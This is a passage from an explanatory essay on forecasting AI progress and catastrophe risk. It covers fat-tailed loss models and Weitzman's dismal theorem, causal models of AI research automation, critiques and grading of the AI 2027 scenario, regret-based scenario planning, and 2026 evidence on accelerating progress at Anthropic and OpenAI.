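In 2008, Taleb warned about small errors in α after estimating it from more than 40,000 samples of economic data. The typical error was more than 1, enough to multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by ten. But by 2020, he and his colleagues described tail properties as potentially "extremely stable and informative". The pandemic fit is closer to the earlier view, because the data are good evidence that the tail is fat but leave its exact shape uncertain. Two standard errors either side of 1.62 give a range for α of about 0.4 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

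### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman studied how much people should pay for protection when the shape of the tail is uncertain. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper bound, a result he called the dismal theorem. His main subject was the climate, but he also listed "runaway computer systems" among the risks to which the result might apply.

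The proof compares how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as people get poorer with how fast the probability of such poverty falls. Let C be future consumption, with today's level set at 1. Economists often write the value of an extra unit as C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If Y is ln C, this value is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. When Y follows a normal distribution whose spread is known, the probability of very low Y shrinks faster than the value grows, so the expected value is finite.

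In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a tail that falls only as a power of Y. An exponential outgrows any power, so the expected value becomes infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes the expected value finite.

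Weitzman then makes the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. That level depends on how highly society values its own survival. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and η is 2. If society values survival at 1,000 times its consumption, it should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times, the figure is 33%. The answer depends largely on this multiple, and nobody knows which value is right.

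William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very special conditions. He first responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), then worked out the argument in a simpler model in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k, the expected loss of welfare is finite whenever k + 2 − η is above zero. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to make the expected loss infinite, because the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk.

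Nordhaus also criticized the assumption that welfare losses are unlimited. This assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

His evidence on the size of the tail is weaker. He examined falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found a tail index of about 4.2, which is too thin a tail for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. But for falls of more than 70% the index was only about 2.4, a fatter tail. The data also contain no global collapse, so they can't show what the tail looks like at the point where the theorem applies.

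In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that the infinity was never the main point. Capping the losses or cutting off the tail removes it, but the result then depends heavily on where the limit is set. He also rejected the suggestion that society could wait and correct course later, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains there after a century. For AI, waiting makes more sense when the operator can switch the system off than when thousands of people have already copied its files.

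Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute and extended the theorem to choices between policies, which answered one of Nordhaus's complaints. Of the criticisms he examined, he accepted only the one about unlimited losses. If it is right, society has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, and data on the tail can't settle that.

Nordhaus's most useful contribution may be a practical test. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a geological fault to allow building. It calculates the best distance for earthquakes that come once a century, then repeats this for rarer and rarer ones. If the distance levels off, the city can adopt it. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200 to 400 to 1,000, there is no best policy within the model, and the planners have to set a limit on other grounds. A government could test a required level of AI insurance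 in the same way.

### Rules in place of forecasts

Capping losses and keeping spare capacity both protect people from errors in estimating the tail. A company can cap its exposure to an AI agent without predicting which mistake the agent will make, by limiting how much money it can spend, which accounts it can reach and how long it can run before someone checks its work. To show why spare capacity matters, Taleb cites a day in August 2007 when Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average number of transactions, and asks whether 29 times would have broken the system.

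For the worst risks, Taleb and colleagues go further and reverse the burden of proof. They want evidence that an activity is safe before it goes ahead, rather than evidence of harm before it is stopped. To keep this from blocking everything, they apply it only to harms that multiply and threaten a whole system. One infection can cause thousands more, whereas car crashes don't multiply this way, so the yearly number of road deaths changes slowly. By the same reasoning, malicious software that copies itself might qualify, but a faulty diagnostic program in one hospital would not.

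They also argue that early precautions cost little. Quarantining travellers at the start of an outbreak is much less expensive than a lockdown, which they describe as a consequence of failing to act sooner.

The objection from Tetlock and colleagues applies even to this narrower rule. They argue that ranking threats requires probabilities, because critics of almost any technology can describe a way for its harms to spread. Weitzman's own paper supports the objection, since he uses judgements of probability to rank climate change above the other catastrophes he lists to which his theorem might apply. He reasons that a large asteroid impact is about 10,000 times less likely than extreme warming, and that genes from modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants that natural selection has already tested. He also asks how to compare the tail of climate change with the tails of its proposed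 remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. AI policy has the same difficulty if delaying a system would also delay defences against some other disaster.

The rules are still useful despite this objection. A ranking based on a factor of 10,000 can hold even if both estimates contain large errors, and a cheap precaution is worth taking over a wide range of probabilities. Expensive precautions are harder to justify without a better estimate. The median expert's estimate of a 1% to 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity could justify a great deal of spending, while a figure a thousand times lower might not, and we have no long record like the one for asteroids to tell us which is closer.

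### When the process keeps changing

A fitted tail describes the future only if the process that produced past events stays stable and the events are comparable. Even epidemics don't fully meet these conditions. The Antonine Plague killed 7.5 million people when the world's population was about 200 million, and the same share of today's population would be about 283 million. Cirillo and Taleb say that rescaling all the tolls this way doesn't change their conclusions. But Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between past pandemics are a poor guide to present risk, because modern travel spreads disease so much faster. Counts taken during an event can also mislead. The data from April 2020 put COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, below the threshold for the fit, and the official count later passed seven million.

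AI breaks both assumptions more severely. Each year's systems are more capable than the last and have more users and wider access to other software, so last year's accidents come from a different process than this year's. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1 in 200 and doubles every year. The first four years have a 93% chance of passing without one, yet the chance in the seventh year alone is 32%. A forecaster who assumed that the yearly chance was constant could not predict this increase from the four years without a disaster.

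Deciding which events are comparable is just as hard. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and an agent that breaks into a company's network are all AI accidents, but they have different causes and different limits on the damage they can do. A tail fitted to all of them together may not describe any of them, but each kind alone has too few large events to fit one.

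These problems affect limits on exposure less than they affect the fitted curve. A spending cap on an AI agent works equally well whether the yearly chance of a serious error is 1 in 200 or 1 in 5, provided the agent can't find a way around it. Determining whether it can requires studying how the system works, because past losses from weaker systems won't show what this one can do.

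## The case for causal models and scenarios

Past trends are least useful for forecasting when the process behind them is changing, and AI has begun to change how AI research is done. People did nearly all the research behind the trends of 2019 to 2024. If AI does much of the research in the next few years, each improvement will affect how soon the next one comes. A line fitted to the earlier years leaves out this feedback, but forecasters can try to include it in a causal model. When nobody understands the causes well enough to build one, planners can write out several possible futures and prepare for each.

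### How AI research feeds back on itself

Models of this feedback borrow from economists' theories of growth. Their central quantity is software efficiency, S, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, is one of the simplest. With some of its letters changed, its first equation is

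growth rate of S = R / S^d

R is the rate of research output, and d measures diminishing returns. Developers find the easy improvements first, so the same amount of research produces slower growth as S rises. If d is 0.5, developers need 41% more research after each doubling of S to keep the growth rate constant.

Research output depends in turn on labour and on computing power for experiments:

R = (L/(1 − f))^a · C^c

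Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. The exponents a and c set how much labour and computing power matter. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI takes over half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. At 99% automation, each gets 100 times as many. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if a is 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 3.2 times.

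Suppose that, with computing power fixed, better software raises research output in proportion to S^p, while the research needed for a given percentage gain in S rises in proportion to S^d. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(p − d). Growth is exponential if p equals d and slows down if p is smaller. If p is larger, every gain in S raises the growth rate, and S eventually grows faster than any exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(d − p) times as long as the one before, so if p exceeds d by only 0.15, each doubling is about 10% shorter than the last.

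Kwa estimates that p is at most about 0.23 and d is between 0.3 and 1, so in his model better software can't cause runaway growth by itself. In the median simulation, AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032 because computing power also keeps growing. Kwa made the model cautious on purpose. For example, it has no separate term for research taste, the skill of choosing what to study and learning from the results, and AI that kept improving at this could push p above d. The model also leaves out the wider economy, which Epoch AI's GATE model includes.

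The model's weak point is the evidence for its parameter values. Kwa calls them educated guesses and says the whole exercise took about 15 hours. He wanted to back-test the model, but AI did so little research before 2025 that there is almost no data to test it on.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose a capability's first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24, and the first n doublings take a total of 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Ten doublings take about 26 months, compared with 40 if each took 4 months. Because 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

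| Change in each doubling time | Five doublings | Ten doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 24 months | 64 months | never |
| No change | 20 months | 40 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 18 months | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 16 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 15% shorter | 15 months | 21 months | 27 months |

Suppose two curves both start with a doubling time of four months, and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the last on one curve and 10% less on the other. After five doublings the curves are less than two months apart, but the 10% curve reaches infinity 40 months earlier. The time to infinity is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, so it doesn't depend on how capable the AI was at the start. Anyone who uses such a curve also has to say where it stops applying.

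### AI 2027 and the shape of its curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, relied partly on a curve of this kind. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. In 2027 its AI takes over all coding, then all AI research, and then becomes superintelligent. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over.

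The AI 2027 forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because their distributions had long tails of later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

An accompanying model forecast when AI would code better than the best human programmers. It started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and about 40% to an ordinary exponential. They then sped up both curves to allow for AI's help with research.

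A computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as titotal examined the code and argued that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the forecast. With those settings, the shrinking-doubling curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting time horizon, even a nanosecond. The time horizon required for a superhuman coder also has little effect on the result. One forecaster thought it was 1.5 months, and another thought 10 years. On the exponential curve, before any speed-up, AI reaches a horizon of 1.5 months after 45 months and a horizon of 10 years after 73. On the shrinking-doubling curve, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months, so the 80-fold disagreement changes the forecast by only eight months.

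Past data could not show which shape of curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time horizons, and they matched about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the model's designers had put AI's contribution at 3% to 30%.

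The team paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several. They defended their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build a better model. They argued that someone has to make decisions about AI, and that refusing to model it only hides the assumptions behind those decisions. titotal preferred plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

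titotal was right about the curve itself. Eleven data points can't support a model with six or more parameters, and simulating it thousands of times doesn't add evidence. But the dispute also showed an advantage of writing a model down instead of relying on a hunch, because an outsider could find the assumption that mattered most and change it.

### The AI Futures Model

The team's next model supported part of the criticism. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, and the team attributed most of the change to better modelling rather than new evidence. In one comparison, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the estimated effect of early AI help with research, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. Another year came from accounting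 for the computing power researchers need for experiments, one from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and one from revised parameters.

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI progresses until a company could replace all its programmers with an "automated coder". The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when this will happen, then adjusts for changes in computing power, staff and AI's own contribution. The second stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also has research taste as good as the best people's. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

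How fast the third stage goes depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings, taste improves too slowly, and if it were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But the simulations also show a sizeable chance of runaway growth. Doublings get shorter in 38% of them, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

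The forecast still depended heavily on the curve's shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing the accelerating time-horizon trend with a plain exponential delayed the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the predicted date was 2030. METR's simpler model avoids time horizons because of this sensitivity.

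*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) partly avoids this problem by adding two other starting points, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If current uplift is 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in an experiment, the wait is 33 months. If it is 4, the average reported in a survey of Anthropic staff, the wait is 13 months. This range is wide, but much narrower than the one that comes from not knowing the shape of the time-horizon curve.

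Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Within a year, the project had moved its forecast dates several years later and then reversed most of that change.

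These swings are a reason to distrust any single date from the model, but its causal structure is still useful because it lets people say exactly where they disagree. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but questions the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. That step might require data from other fields that takes a long time to collect, and a measurement of research speed at Anthropic can't show whether it does.

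### Grading the story against events

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for people to check it. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared each quantity's actual change with its change in the story, and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the story, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual top score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. The team then used the overall pace to correct the story's dates. An event the story placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months at 65% of the pace and happen in late 2027.

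Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than the story predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the story's $18 billion. The gap was much larger by September 2026, when the story had the leading company earning $38 billion a year and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The story's revenue forecast was still better than most, since the superforecasters had also expected too little. But this doesn't confirm the story's mechanism, because in the February grading revenue was ahead of schedule while AI's contribution to research, which was supposed to drive everything else, was behind.

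The overall grade depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The second figure is higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In August the team raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. They also admitted some clear misses, such as the prediction that China would by then have merged its AI projects into a national effort, which they saw no sign of.

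An outside grader faced the same difficulty. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions and, after a year, counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as "emerging" or not yet testable. The scenario's success rate was therefore 87% among predictions with a clear verdict, or 51% among all 53.

### Planning for several futures at once

Scenario planners often avoid probabilities. They list the forces that could shape the future, pick those that are both important and uncertain, and combine them into a few contrasting stories. A government might pick the speed of AI progress and the number of companies at the frontier. Two possible outcomes for each give four futures, and the government then asks how its present plans would fare in each one. The think tank CFG began its AI scenarios by listing 25 candidate forces, following the practice of the oil company Shell and of climate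 researchers. This method suits questions where nobody can bound the range of outcomes.

Robust decision-making, a method developed largely at RAND, makes the comparison systematic. Analysts simulate how each of a set of possible decisions would turn out in many futures, often thousands. They look for the conditions in which each decision fails, revise the decision to cope with those conditions, and run the simulation again. They aim for a decision that does tolerably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

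One common measure is regret, the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same future. Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend to defend hospitals and power grids against AI-run cyberattacks. It can wait, build full defences now, or start small and keep staff and contracts ready to expand. The costs below are invented. They are in billions of dollars and include the damage from attacks.

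| Choice | Cost if AI progress is slow | Cost if it is rapid | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Full defences now | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Start small, ready to expand | 2 | 26 | 6 |

Starting small is never the cheapest choice, but its greatest regret is the lowest. The government can choose it for that reason without estimating how likely rapid progress is, but judging whether the choice is sensible still requires a rough probability. If the government cares about average cost, waiting is better when the chance of rapid progress is below about 3%, and full defences are better when it is above 57%. Starting small is best between those values, and it is much easier to judge whether the chance falls in that range than whether it is 20% or 30%.

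The method's results depend on which futures analysts include. If they leave out a future in which attackers disable the expansion plan, starting small will look safer than it is. But if they include every conceivable disaster, the worst one will determine the decision, however unlikely it is.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applies this thinking to AI that can do most economically valuable work. The review for RAND, which language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show which methods deserve trust. Forecasts also vary with the definition used. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the automation of all jobs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare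 for forecast outcomes before anyone agrees on their probability, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan.

They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them change course. Their triggers include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Good triggers let a government put off expensive measures without forgetting about them, but someone has to be able to tell when they have been met. METR has had trouble measuring the longest time horizons, and only the companies know how much of their research AI does. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026. If he was right, the second trigger was close to being met when the review came out.

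Preparing for several futures includes preparing for those in which the crucial events come late. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is equally bad whether it needs more time than that or fails if the crucial events come later.

### Vivid stories and loose scoring

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but can make it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the longer story can't come true unless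 the shorter one does too. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

A long scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each of 53 independent predictions, the chance that all of them come true is about 0.4%. The predictions in a real scenario are positively correlated, so the chance for one like *AI 2027* is higher, but still small. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed one is valuable even if it is unlikely.

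That defence is reasonable if readers treat the story as an example, but weaker if they remember it as the forecast, which a title with a year in it encourages. It would help to publish the probability of the main outcome next to the story, or to write a slow story in as much detail as the fast one, so that neither seems more likely just because it is more vivid.

A detailed story also gives critics more to attack. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economics of *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, implausible, and proposes that readers can dismiss a whole scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd. This rule is fair when the rest of the scenario depends on that premise. An error about diminishing returns would undermine the claim that AI will speed up research, but an error about China's national AI project would not.

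Scoring is a harder problem to solve. A Brier score can't be calculated for a scenario without probabilities, and a sympathetic grader can nearly always find that events are "roughly on track". The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing its grades, including the bad ones, but it chose the measures, the weights and which predictions to drop. An outside body could make all of these choices before the events. It could also grade the early links in the causal chain separately from the outcomes, since a scenario's revenue forecast can be correct even when its causal account is wrong.

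Conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues recommend, can make scenarios easier to test and more useful to governments. For example, forecasters could estimate when AI will automate coding if computing power keeps growing at its present rate, and again if export controls halve that growth. Only one of these conditions can come true, so only one forecast can be scored, and the comparison between them remains a judgement about cause and effect.

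A condition can also make a forecast hard to prove wrong. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and companies or governments have slowed development even a little, the forecasters can say that their condition was not met. They could prevent this by stating beforehand what would count as a slowdown and how likely they think it is.

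## Whether capability trends hold and what they foretell

A forecast that AI will automate programming by 2028 contains two predictions. The first is that some measure of capability, such as a capability index or the time horizon, will keep rising at a certain rate. The second is that AI will be able to do the job once the measure reaches a certain level. Either can be right when the other is wrong. Events in 2026 tested both, as progress sped up at two of the leading companies and AI gained abilities that nobody had linked in advance to a particular level of any measure.

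### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

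The researchers set the range of 1.3 to 3 around the estimate by their own judgement, and a statistical estimate gives a narrower range. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research, but calls that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project reached the same figure.

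Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave much higher numbers in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster programmer doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR's own team disagreed about some of the reasoning, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic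 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The public part of the evidence fits other explanations too. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time speed-up at different times. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR itself notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

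These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic has only caught up with a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier, its new slope should hold steady until someone finds another method. If AI is speeding up AI research, the slope should get steeper again. A single year at the new pace can't show which is happening. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

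### A sevenfold change at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. They measure pretraining by its loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. At a loss of 0.99, the model gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, on geometric average.

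In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more detailed account that fits this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at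 once. If gw is right, the company has been working through a backlog, and the decline should slow when the backlog runs out.

Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Zvi notes that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later decline look more sudden. The sample of code is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

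A model trained on more text like the sample used to measure its loss will predict that sample better without necessarily being more capable in general. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared models by their test scores instead of their loss. In small-scale experiments, it found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If most progress comes from changing the data, a loss curve on one fixed sample is hard to interpret.

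Comparing companies is harder still. Microsoft's AI chief objects that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft avoided this problem for one model, MAI-2 Base, by using OpenAI's own sample and method of splitting text, and the model scored 0.819.

### What a forecaster using the old trend would have missed

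The size of the error depends on what the forecaster was predicting. The top score on Epoch AI's public index has kept rising by about 14 points a year, so someone who extended that line would have done well. Zvi says that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

On dprkay's chart, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. A forecaster who extended the old line from October 2025 would have been about 14 points too low a year later. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version, 14 points are nearly three doublings, and the forecast would have put the time horizon at about a seventh of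 its actual length.

The old trend in OpenAI's loss would have been the most misleading. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91. If the loss of OpenAI's models had kept falling by 0.022 a year, it would have reached 0.76 around the beginning of 2030, but it reached that level in 2026.

Before that, loss had instead understated progress. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from training models to reason. Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no progress during the years when capability indexes rose faster than before.

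Forecasters who expected AI to help with research also underestimated the size of the effect, which they could not have extrapolated from any past trend. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Abilities at each level of loss

OpenAI's record also lists what its models could do at each level. The percentages in the table are calculated from the loss, assuming, as is usual, that the loss uses natural logarithms.

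| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who wrote the post, says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

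In the last row, going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the 2026 rate and about three years at the old one. Those estimates are far apart, but they still give a forecast of timing, whereas the entry for what AI will be able to do is blank.

Loss also leaves out much of what determines ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's Chinese-language report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Lorica (2026),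 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

So models with the same loss can differ by 22 index points, which is about a year and a half of progress at the public rate. A forecaster who wants to predict abilities from loss also has to predict what developers will do with the model afterwards.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

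Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores rose sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, but a later and much larger Google model beat chance.

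A threshold effect can produce such a jump from steady progress. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task, and a model's error rate per step halves every year. If errors are independent, the chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting one step right.

| Year | One step right | 10 steps right | 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 17% | 0.000003% |
| 2 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
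| 3 | 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100-step tasks, the model would almost certainly score zero for two years and then rise from 2% to 61% over the next three, even though nothing unusual happened in year three. A forecaster who measured single steps could have predicted the whole right-hand column, but the test scores alone showed no trend to extend.

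In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that smaller models' loss on such tasks fell while their scores stayed flat.

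This explains many of the jumps, but people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, however good the rest of it is. Later work also found that a gentler scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes on the same data and compared them at equal loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size, but on some tests they did no better than guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even with partial credit.

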